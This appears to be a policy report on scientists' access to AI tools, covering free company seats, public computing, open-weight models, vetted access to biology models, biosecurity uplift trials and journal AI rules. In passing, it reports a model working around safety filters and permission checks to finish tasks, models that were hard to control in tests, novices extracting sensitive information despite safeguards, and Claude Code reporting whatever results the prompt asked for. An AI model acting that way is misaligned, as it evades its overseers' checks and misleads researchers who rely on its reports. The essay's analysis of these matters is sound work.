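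Access to data can be as limited as access to models. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), researchers without access to AI companies' usage records can only read the analyses that companies choose to publish, or study public datasets that lean towards casual use. Social scientists at rich universities have no advantage here over those at poor ones, because neither can buy the records.

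Where researchers live can determine whether they have access to a tool at all, regardless of its price or their skill. Until late September 2026, anyone who opened Claude in the Democratic Republic of the Congo saw a notice that it was not available in their region. Mbaya (2026) describes in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* how people there used it anyway through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. The country's Ministry of Digital Economy then announced that Claude was officially available, following what it called official outreach to Anthropic. Neither the ministry nor Anthropic explained what had changed. A university can hardly rely on such a workaround for its laboratories' software, even if individuals can use one.

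Since 2022, the United States has required export licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times. A Chinese university with the money and engineers to build its own computing cluster may still be unable to buy the chips it wants.

*How countries can end the capability overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) compares more than 70 of the countries that use ChatGPT most. Some used three times as much of the models' advanced reasoning per person as others, and income alone did not explain the difference. The typical heavy user used about seven times as much as the typical user. OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it wants governments as partners, and the figures cover the whole population rather than scientists. The comparison also leaves out countries where few people use ChatGPT, so the real spread between countries is probably wider than threefold.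 But the sevenfold difference between users suggests that training people to use the tools they already have would help a good deal.

### Falling prices or unreleased models?

Price and skill matter more to most scientists today than access to the models that companies keep private. Trišović and colleagues found that the models scientists adopted were, on average, three to six years old by the time the scientists' papers appeared. A scientist who relies on a five-year-old image classifier doesn't need to wait for OpenAI's next model, because better tools are already available, often free or for a few dollars.

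No outside mathematician could use, at any price, the OpenAI model that made progress on 372 mathematical problems in October. OpenAI decided which problems to try, and a mathematician who had spent years on one of them could read the solution afterwards but had no chance to find it with the same tool. If OpenAI releases an equally strong model a few months later, mathematicians will have access but will still have lost the chance to solve those problems first, and they give credit to whoever proves a theorem first. The same delay would matter little to a chemist whose experiments take a year.

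Developers never released 27% of the models that Trišović and colleagues listed (26% in the revised version). That figure is a poor guide to how many of the strongest models are withheld, because a student's abandoned prototype counts the same as a company's flagship. Developers also withhold models for different reasons, including safety, and these reasons raise separate questions about who should have the models.

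Unreleased models affect few researchers, but those few include the people competing for the most prized results. More researchers will be affected if more of science comes to resemble mathematics, where a stronger model can produce a finished result without a laboratory.

### Free seats from the companies

OpenAI runs the largest programme. In July it promised 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced models through 2027, starting with institutions with high research activity. Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), the company valued the offer at a year of its $200-a-month Pro plan. In the first lottery, OpenAI could grant only about one in six or seven of the seats requested.

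In November OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 people. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announces 50,000 new grants, each covering the recipient and up to two collaborators. The new seats are for ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month. At list prices, a year of 100,000 Pro seats would be worth $240 million, compared with $48 million for 200,000 Plus seats. OpenAI has kept the terms of its earlier awards, and Plus users still get its frontier models, with tighter usage limits. But the programme now reaches more people by giving each new participant much less.

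OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits applications to research faculty and postdocs in supported countries who have published in the past three years, in one of seven fields, including biology and physics. Doctoral students can join only as collaborators. Sociologists, historians and people returning from a long career break cannot apply.

UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018, so 200,000 seats would reach a little over 2% of them. That is still respectable for a single company, since many of these researchers work in industry and have employers who can pay.

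Because the lottery assigned seats by chance, comparing the winners' later work with the losers' would avoid the selection effect that makes AI users look so productive in most studies of AI in research. The comparison would measure the value of a free seat rather than of AI itself, since losers could still have bought a subscription. The November round doesn't allow the same comparison, because people who apply within hours differ from people who apply late.

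Anthropic's offer is smaller and more explicit about what happens when it ends. In August it opened 10,000 seats and said it planned to add many more (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). Under the *Claude Team plan for scientists*, the head of a research group at a university or nonprofit institute can add standard seats for free, or seats with five times the usage for $15 a month instead of the regular $100. These prices last 12 months, after which seats renew at whatever the plan then costs.

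A group with ten of the larger seats would pay $1,800 in the first year, and $12,000 in the second if the price then rose to $100 a seat per month. By then, the group would have built its analysis scripts and habits around Claude, and its students might never have used anything else. Anthropic may also return a group to standard pricing after 90 days without activity, which could happen to a small team of field biologists away for a long season.

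Companies have commercial reasons for such generosity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) suggests that the free seats could help OpenAI sell to universities. Software firms have long given students cheap licences for the same reason, and the students benefited too. But a supplier can change the terms when its interests change. Between July and November, OpenAI cut the number of collaborators from four to two and moved new grants to a cheaper plan, and it had no obligation to keep the original terms.

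Both companies award credits to selected projects that need more usage than a subscription allows. Anthropic has supported hundreds of projects since May 2025, mostly in biology until this summer. *AI for Science expands to foundations and institutions* (2026) names 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. These partnerships could weaken the objection that company grants let the seller decide which science deserves support, but only if the partners choose the projects themselves.

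Universities could depend less on favours if they bought access together, as library consortia buy journals. Large buyers do get discounts. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists an agreement that gives American government bodies 40% off several Claude products. But publishers raised journal prices for decades once no university could do without the journals, and AI companies might do the same. AI companies do face stronger competition, because chatbots, unlike journals, can replace each other. That should hold prices down as long as switching suppliers stays easy.

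### Public computing

Governments can give researchers computing power that no company can withdraw. The main US program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. US-based researchers submit proposals, and successful applicants get time on public supercomputers or on resources that companies have donated.

The pilot is now becoming more permanent. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up an operations centre for it, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). NSF is also creating regional hubs with state and local governments to bring computing to researchers, students and teachers. The scale is $100 million and ten hubs to begin with (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research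 Infrastructure*). A separate $83 million round of awards goes to NSF's programme for shared research data.

If the first ten hubs split the whole $100 million equally, each would get $10 million. That would buy 200 advanced chips, assuming each costs $50,000 including its share of the server, network and building. For a state's smaller colleges, this would be a real improvement over having none, but it would not match what the companies have. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full national resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

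Company pledges are larger than these public programmes. OpenAI's support for outside research totals more than $250 million through 2027, and Anthropic has committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' contribution, because a company that values its gift at list price gives up much less than that if the capacity would otherwise have gone unused, while a public agency has to pay for chips in cash.

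Britain and the European Union began their access programmes with supercomputers. The British AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with more than 5,000 advanced chips that opened fully in 2025. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Academics apply for time and use it free. The EU shares machines through a joint body, EuroHPC, which by October 2025 had chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and small companies use them. Both systems serve their own residents, so a researcher in a country without such a programme gets no access through either.

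Public programmes have to choose between spreading their machines across many groups and concentrating them in a few. A programme with a 5,000-chip computer can give 1,000 groups five chips each, enough to run or adapt a medium-sized model, or give one group all of them for several months to train a new model from scratch. Reviewers who score proposals on merit tend to favour groups with a record of using such machines, and those groups usually have some already. To narrow the gap, a programme would need to reserve a share of its machines for first-time users and pay for people to help them.

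Researchers also can't install closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT on public computers like Isambard-AI. Unless the state buys access to those models as well, public computing is useful for work with language models mainly because some developers publish theirs.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Trišović and colleagues first reported that 92% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open-weight, then revised the share to 78%. Scientists adapted open models to their own data in 42% of adoptions, compared with 23% for closed models.

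Open models have benefits besides price. A laboratory can run one on its own machines, so patient records never leave the hospital. It can also keep the exact version it used, so another group can rerun the analysis in ten years, whereas a company may retire a closed model within a year or two. Because any firm may host an open model and sell access to it, no single supplier can set the price or end the service. An open model may also be the only strong one legitimately available to a chemist in a country that Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve.

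Researchers who download a model still need hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 0.1 gigabytes of memory and fits on a phone. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes. A data-centre chip has roughly 100 gigabytes, so the model needs at least ten chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars. Few departments can buy that many, but a university or national computing centre can buy them and share them among hundreds of users. Chip export rules limit this route, because researchers who can download a model may still be unable to get the machines to run it.

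The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. That delay may be too long for a mathematician racing to prove a result, but it hardly matters to the typical scientist in Trišović's data, whose model is already several years old. The gap may matter more as research moves to agents, because small differences in reliability compound over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, compared with about 13% for an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time.

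Scientists are moving towards closed models. From 2020 to 2023, their use of closed models grew by 336% a year, from a low base, compared with 20% for open models. Much of the growth came from the largest language models, and the closed versions were better for many tasks.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot delete their copies or force them to install a correction. This is the main attraction for researchers who depend on the model, because it guarantees that they can keep using it. It is also the main objection to opening the strongest models, because a dangerous ability discovered after release stays available to everyone.

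The guarantee covers only models that already exist. Most open models come from companies, which publish them to attract customers or weaken competitors, and could stop. A university that relies on open models therefore can't be sure that new ones will be available in three years. Public funding for training open scientific models would reduce that uncertainty, and the smaller specialised models that biologists and chemists mostly use would cost much less to train than a general one.

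### Whom each remedy reaches

The remedies complement each other, because each leaves out different people.

| Researcher | Free company seat | US public computing | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry professor at an American university | Can apply | Can apply | Yes |
| Doctoral student in the same group | If the professor invites them | Through the professor | Yes |
| Sociologist at the same university | Outside OpenAI's listed fields | Can apply | Yes |
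| Chemistry professor abroad, in a country the companies serve | Can apply | No | Yes, with local machines or money to rent them |
| Chemistry professor in a country they do not serve | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |

The professor who can use every tool needed help least. The cheapest improvement would be to change the eligibility rules, since a free seat costs the company about the same whether it goes to a sociologist or a physicist. Reaching the people in the bottom two rows of the table would also require either machines in their own countries or grants that pay for hosted open models. A foundation could give 10,000 researchers $240 each to spend with any provider for $2.4 million a year, and the researchers could switch if a supplier changed its terms.

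Wider access would not give people the skill to use the tools well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* argues that AI may spread the products of research without spreading the ability to produce them. It also cites a simulation in which AI floods journals with submissions. The first researchers to adopt AI gain, then acceptance rates fall for everyone, and junior academics at less prestigious institutions lose most. Free access would help those academics write more, but their papers would compete with everyone else's extra papers for the same reviewers and about the same number of journal places.

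## Who should be allowed tools that could cause harm?

Most of the barriers that keep scientists from AI tools don't improve safety. But in biology, the companies with the strongest models restrict them on purpose because they fear a few users might cause harm.

Biologists have long worried about dual-use research, whose methods or results can be used for good or harm. If a laboratory learns why one virus spreads more easily than another, it can design a better vaccine, but someone else could use the same finding to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the same problem in computer security, where skill at finding flaws helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them. Biological harm is harder to undo, though, because a software company can release a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months at best.

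Restrictions can also lead to deaths. OpenAI's biodefence plan includes natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents among biological threats, alongside deliberate misuse. A model that could help an attacker might also help vaccine makers respond sooner to an epidemic, so withholding it from everyone isn't necessarily the safe choice.

The restricted tools are already strong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports a test on unpublished RNA sequences that compared the model with 57 earlier scores by human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at predicting what a sequence does, and at about the 84th at generating new sequences. Picking the best of ten inflates the model's ranking, but few laboratories employ experts who score that high.

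### Whom a dangerous tool helps

The dispute about who gains from AI matters here too. A tool that mainly amplifies experts adds little to a novice's power to do harm and much more to a skilled wrongdoer's, while one that mainly helps novices adds more to the novice's.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 unskilled people want to do serious harm, each with a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and ten skilled people want to do the same, each with a 2% chance. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 0.1 from the unskilled group and 0.2 from the skilled group. Suppose also that the provider of an AI tool checks users' credentials, which stops 95% of the unskilled wrongdoers but only 20% of the skilled ones, most of whom have real laboratory jobs.

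| Tool | Successes added by unskilled people | Successes added by skilled people | Total added, no check | Total added, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling (multiplies unskilled people's chances by 10 and skilled people's by 1.2) | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Amplifying (multiplies unskilled people's chances by 1.2 and skilled people's by 5) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The check removes about 92% of the added danger from the levelling tool but only 22% from the amplifying one. So if AI mostly helps experts, checking who users are does little good, and the provider has to watch what approved users do. If AI can do the work by itself, as the replacement view predicts, skill stops mattering and the danger looks more like that of a levelling tool.

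### What trials with novices have found

The relevant measure is uplift, researchers' term for how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available resources. Researchers usually compare AI with the internet, since a would-be attacker already has access to it.

The best trial so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site and others. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model an advanced procedure in virology. The researchers randomly let 77 of them use LLMs and gave the other 76 only the internet. Four people with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five without. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with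 LLMs and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect on completion. Reliably detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group. The models tested are also more than a year old. However, the novices worked in an equipped laboratory, which a lone wrongdoer would have to arrange.

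AI made a much larger difference to work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use LLMs with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate (interval 2.6 to 6.9). Four of the sets also had scores from experts using the internet, and the novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of them. The LLMs often did better alone than with a novice, which looks more like AI replacing novices than raising them to the level of experts. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

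These results are consistent with each other if hands-on skill is the bottleneck. A novice can copy a correct answer from a screen but may still contaminate a dish of cells. This is somewhat reassuring about 2025 models, but it would be less so if assistants learned to coach people through physical work, for instance by watching video of the bench.

There seems to be no comparable trial with trained biologists, so nobody has measured how much AI would improve a skilled wrongdoer's chances. Skilled misuse is still a real concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. The case doesn't show how much the models would have helped them, but they might well have passed a check on scientific credentials.

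### How vetted access works

Companies have responded with vetted access, giving a powerful tool only to users whose identity, institution and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's arrangements for GPT-Rosalind are the easiest to follow because the company publishes a lot about them.

**Who applies.** Organisations, rather than individuals, usually apply for access. OpenAI launched the model in April 2026 for business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. An employee authorised to represent the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator gives final approval. Laboratories at American universities without an enterprise contract have had a separate academic plan since October. Under that plan, the head of the laboratory applies, and approval does not extend to the rest of the university, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind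 for life sciences research*.

Since May, a biodefence programme has offered sponsored use of the model to teams building defences such as outbreak detection. The programme is open to qualified applicants in any country, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI also extended access to selected government partners and to CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics.

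OpenAI's *Request access* lists three requirements for an organisation. It must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It must have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. It must also limit the model to people with an approved need for it. The person who submits the form then shows a government ID. Biodefence applicants describe who will do what, when and where, and answer questions on responsible use and security.

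Nearly all of this concerns the customer organisation, which OpenAI relies on to know its own scientists.

OpenAI gives approved organisations access in two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and interpreting protocols. Research covers what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and only this tier includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which has been released to a limited set of organisations. Discovery customers must pass another review to move up to Research. OpenAI tells administrators at enterprise customers to enable the model only for approved users. It also lets vetted organisations use its ordinary models for legitimate biology.

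OpenAI does not publish exactly what it records, but it says monitoring is stricter in Discovery than in Research. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself turn on "zero data retention", an option under which the company doesn't store a customer's exchanges, so it presumably keeps records unless the customer arranges otherwise.

**How access ends.** OpenAI expects customers to revoke a user's access promptly when the need for it ends. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) for Claude, the company may respond to a suspected violation by warning the user, slowing or limiting their use, suspending them or cutting them off. Because suspicion is enough, Anthropic can act quickly, but some innocent users will lose access.

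Anthropic restricts a general model instead of selling a specialised one. Its Fable and Mythos models share an underlying system but have different safeguards, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs (2026). Filters on Fable send many biology requests to an older Opus model. Vetted scientists can have those filters relaxed through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic launched by invitation only in September. By August, the company had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations and describes it as its most capable model for life-sciences research (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

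When a filter is the main barrier between the public and a dangerous ability, anyone who gets around the filter gains that ability. A separate model that the company never offers to the public avoids this problem, but the public models still have to be weak enough, or filtered well enough, to be safe.

### Models and DNA orders that vetting cannot reach

Vetted access works only for models that a company runs on its own machines. *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on a dataset of 480 AI models built for biology. Many such models are small and free to download, and a provider can't check who uses a model once people have downloaded it.

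One proposal is to control the data instead. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that over a hundred scientists want stricter limits on training AI with sensitive biological data. Some developers already exclude such data voluntarily. The team behind Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. But other researchers later showed that further training on such data could restore some of the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore works best if the data are hard to get, which is a case for controlling new and especially sensitive datasets and keeping other biological data open.

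Another proposal is to check orders for DNA. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies, and since 2009 an industry consortium has compared its members' orders with lists of dangerous sequences and checked who is buying. But in 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that screening software missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned, and that improved software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first partners in OpenAI's biodefence programme, is developing software that assesses an order by what the sequence would do, which should be harder to evade than a comparison with a list.

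Screening DNA orders has a big advantage over vetting AI users, because it works whichever model the customer used, or if they used none. It also interferes less with ordinary science, since scientists ask about pathogens much more often than they order pathogen genes. Its main weakness is that an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so it works best when the law requires every supplier to do it. A government that adopts only one new measure would probably get more safety from mandatory DNA screening than from stricter access to chatbots. Data controls do the most to reduce the risk from specialised models, and vetted access covers planning and troubleshooting, which DNA suppliers don't see.

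### Objections to vetting

Critics object that safeguards refuse legitimate work, and Anthropic's experience supports this. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash when it emerged that Fable 5 rerouted questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic explains that it began with a very broad filter because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts to allow harmless uses.

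Some wrongful refusals are unavoidable because wrongdoers are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. This is a good argument for vetting, because if 90% of the harmless requests came from vetted scientists who were exempt from the filter, wrongful refusals would fall to about 100.

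That helps only people who can pass the check. GPT-Rosalind's first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, which have compliance departments and security staff. A two-person start-up or a good biologist between jobs has no misconduct process to describe. OpenAI's academic plan covers only American universities, so a laboratory in Ghana needs an enterprise or business agreement, or a project that suits the biodefence programme. Researchers in poorer countries often study the infectious diseases where these tools would be most useful. And as the table of wrongdoers suggests, excluding people who can't pass the check does little for safety if the main danger is a skilled insider.

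The companies can reply that they assess applicants' controls, not their prestige, and OpenAI lists nonprofit and government-affiliated teams among the biodefence applicants it welcomes. But a small group can't easily build those controls. A larger institution could help by hosting outside researchers on its secure systems and taking responsibility for their conduct. Universities already do something similar when they let visitors work under supervision in high-security laboratories.

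Another objection is that companies make poor gatekeepers because they decide alone, explain little and have interests of their own. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* states that the company cannot give detailed feedback on refusals. Applications to Anthropic's credit scheme for scientists undergo a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic's judging decisions are final. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), Anthropic has also set up its own biology laboratory, so it could end up deciding whether a rival drug developer may use its best model. There is no sign that it has abused this position, but an applicant refused without reasons can't tell whether the company was being cautious or protecting its own interests.

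The best argument for the companies' role is that only the provider sees the requests, so only the provider can notice that an approved user's questions have drifted from cancer to something else. Scientists whom one company turns away can try another, which limits any single firm's power but also gives a wrongdoer more than one chance.

Insiders who pass every check are the hardest case. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, although a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the source. Ivins had decades of experience and official permission to work with the bacterium, so he would have passed a check of credentials, purpose and institution.

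Monitoring is the main protection against insiders, so OpenAI's choice to monitor its Research tier less strictly than Discovery looks questionable. Research customers have passed a harder review and have commercial secrets to guard, which are reasons for lighter monitoring. But if AI mostly amplifies skill, the use that most needs monitoring is that of the most skilled people with the strongest model. A customer could do some of the monitoring itself without sending its secrets to OpenAI, for instance by having a second scientist check unusual requests.

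### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can avoid choosing among outsiders by releasing a model to none of them. Anthropic once took this position on Mythos 5, saying it could not make the model public because it outperformed people at some hacking tasks.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

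Anthropic is right that internal use leaves serious risks. Keeping a model private prevents strangers from misusing it, but employees can still do so, thieves can try to copy it, and the model itself may do things nobody wanted. Anthropic found that in internal use Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, apparently to finish its assigned task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, but that could mean up to 1,000 cases in ten million responses, and a company that uses agents for most of its work produces millions of responses.

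Secrecy also hinders research, as outside mathematicians found when OpenAI did not release the model behind its October results. If companies did the same in biology, their own staff would choose which diseases the strongest tools were used to study, and fewer outsiders would find the tools' faults.

A middle course is to let outsiders inspect a model without letting them use it for their own ends. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Evaluators must not own shares in the company. Outside inspection makes secrecy safer, but the company still decides what to do, so an evaluator who finds a danger can only publish and persuade.

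### Who should do the vetting

Companies do most of the vetting today, but they are not the only candidates.

| Who vets | What it knows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | What users ask the model | Has commercial interests and gives few reasons |
| University | The researcher's conduct, training and project | Cannot see the AI records, benefits from approving its own staff, and leaves out people who don't work there |
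| Government | Criminal and security records | May judge by nationality or politics, and stops at its borders |
| Independent body | Only what the others share with it | Does not yet exist for AI users, and needs money and legal authority |

Governments have the most experience controlling access to dangerous tools. In the United States, scientists who want to work with the most dangerous pathogens must pass an FBI security check, and their laboratories must register. The government has used much cruder methods on AI. Earlier in 2026, it restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, which it later lifted, according to DIGIT. Such controls shut out a malaria researcher in Nairobi without stopping a dangerous American. Government review also has gaps, since the White House's AI framework, finished in August, leaves open-weight models out of federal security review,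 according to the trade publication Forkast.

Universities have committees that review risky experiments, whose members may know that a colleague's project makes sense or that the colleague has been behaving oddly. An outside reviewer would rarely learn either of these things. But universities vary widely in how seriously they take this work, and they benefit when better tools help their staff win grants.

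An independent body could check a scientist once and issue a credential that every AI company and DNA supplier accepted. That would cost a small laboratory much less than applying to each provider separately, and it would give people somewhere to appeal. The body could also certify institutions in poorer countries that no company has had a commercial reason to examine. Anthropic's outside evaluators assess models, not users, so they don't fill this role. The Geneva-based nonprofit IBBIS is a partial precedent in DNA screening, since it already offers suppliers free software and develops common standards.

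The best arrangement would probably split responsibility for controlling access. Universities would vouch for people and projects, an independent body would set the standard and hear appeals, governments would check security records and make the rules binding, and companies would watch for misuse, since only they can see it. Companies would also need a duty to report serious cases to someone with the power to investigate, because a determined scientist whose account was merely closed could apply elsewhere.

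## Rules that keep people answerable for research done with AI

A scientist who passes every check on identity and purpose can still publish a false result if they rush and don't open a cited paper or rederive a formula. Journals, archives and funders have written rules against such carelessness, most of them since 2023. These errors are well documented, but there is much less evidence that the rules reduce them.

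### A name behind every claim

Publishers agree most closely on the principle that people answer for everything in a paper. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) compares 49 policies from publishers, societies and journals, of which 45 rule out listing AI as an author and none allows it. *Use of AI by Authors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), explains that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy or originality of the work. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary of the publisher's August rules, states that accountability "cannot be delegated to AI systems".

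Fabricated references are the easiest sign of carelessness to count. The Next Web reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found them in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 by early 2026, a tenfold rise.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would impose a one-year ban on authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. He explained that after such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

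CERN Courier (2026) explains how the year-long ban works, drawing on arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. The evidence might be a citation to a nonexistent paper, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Software flags suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. After the ban ends, many authors must get work through peer review before posting it on arXiv, which typically lifts its restrictions after three such papers.

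arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it would let the collaboration find and discipline the member at fault. So the idea that every author answers for every line already gives way when the author list is long enough.

There seem to be no figures yet on whether the ban has reduced invented references. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. It also penalizes authors for visible signs of carelessness, which they can remove without becoming more careful. An author could run a program that deletes every reference it cannot find, without reading the rest. The wrong formula in Schwartz's draft would have left no such sign. The ban will probably reduce invented references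 more than it reduces errors.

### Disclosure, and where the rules conflict

Without disclosure, readers and referees don't know which parts of a paper need a harder look. Of the 49 policies, 44 require authors to disclose AI use, three cover only AI used in the research itself, and one does not require disclosure. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, users should disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose". Springer Nature sorts uses into green, amber and red. The *Science* journals set a rule for each use, according to Manusights' *Science Advances AI Policy*.

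| Use of AI | ICMJE | Springer Nature | *Science* journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing the language | Disclose | Green: disclosure welcome but optional | No declaration |
| Drafting passages | Disclose | Amber: disclose and verify | Declare, with model and version |
| Analysing data | Disclose | Mostly amber: disclose and verify | Describe in the methods, with model and version |

An author who moves a paper from *Science* to a medical journal may therefore have to declare a use of AI that *Science* did not require them to declare. Springer Nature also puts "extensive copy editing" in the amber group, so authors have to judge when copy editing becomes extensive.

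Few authors disclose their use of AI. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to JAMA Network and BMJ journals did so. True use was probably higher, since nearly half the scientists in Google's survey used AI every day. According to Enago, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, made undisclosed AI involvement grounds for retraction in August 2025.

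### Does disclosure punish honest authors?

Authors have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI. In 13 experiments published in 2025, the management scholars Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted others less after they disclosed using it. If one AI user in ten discloses and referees mark that paper down, the other nine gain an advantage over the honest author. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use, but this deters people from hiding it only if exposure is likely. Nobody in these experiments was refereeing a manuscript, so the size of the penalty in publishing is unknown.

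Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, add that enforcement hurts some honest authors more than others. They cite a 2023 test of seven AI detectors, which were almost always right about essays by native English speakers but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of those by non-native speakers as AI-written. Of the non-native essays, 97.8% were flagged by at least one detector. Newer detectors may do better, but a journal that relies on one could accuse people who wrote every word themselves.

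These are objections to how people use disclosures more than to disclosure itself. A journal could ask every author the same tick-box questions, so that no one can stay silent and a false answer is a clear offence. It could also show referees the answers only after they have scored the paper. *Science*'s policy of exempting language polishing seems better than ICMJE's. It spares the authors with most to fear from disclosure, and readers lose little, because they need to know that AI chose the statistical test much more than that it corrected the prepositions.

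### What funders ask

Funders' rules apply earlier, when scientists write a proposal. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original ideas, and it accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. In a milder 2023 notice, the National Science Foundation encouraged applicants to say how they used AI and barred reviewers from uploading proposals to tools the agency has not approved.

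In Britain, funders including UK Research and Innovation and the Wellcome Trust issued a joint statement in 2023 asking applicants to acknowledge AI-generated material and telling reviewers not to put applications into AI tools. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, first issued in 2024, researchers are responsible for their output and should name the tools they used substantially. Funders often revise such rules, but as written they conflict. An applicant who let AI draft most of a proposal and acknowledged it would have complied with the British statement but broken the NIH rule.

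### Keeping the prompts and the code

Without records, nobody can reconstruct how a result came about. In November 2023 the *Science* journals began asking for the full prompt and the tool's version, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. The surgical journal PJOHNS also asks for the time and date of the query in its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

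This works well for one question to a chatbot but badly for a project like Schwartz's, which took 51,000 messages. Sending them again would not reproduce his paper, because the same model answers differently from one run to the next and companies retire old models. Saved code is more useful for reproducing a number, since it can be run again without any AI.

Prompts are still worth keeping because they show what the scientist hoped to find. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code nearly always reported that the evidence supported the hypothesis when the prompt asked for supporting results. Without the prompts, a reader of those reports could easily miss the reason.

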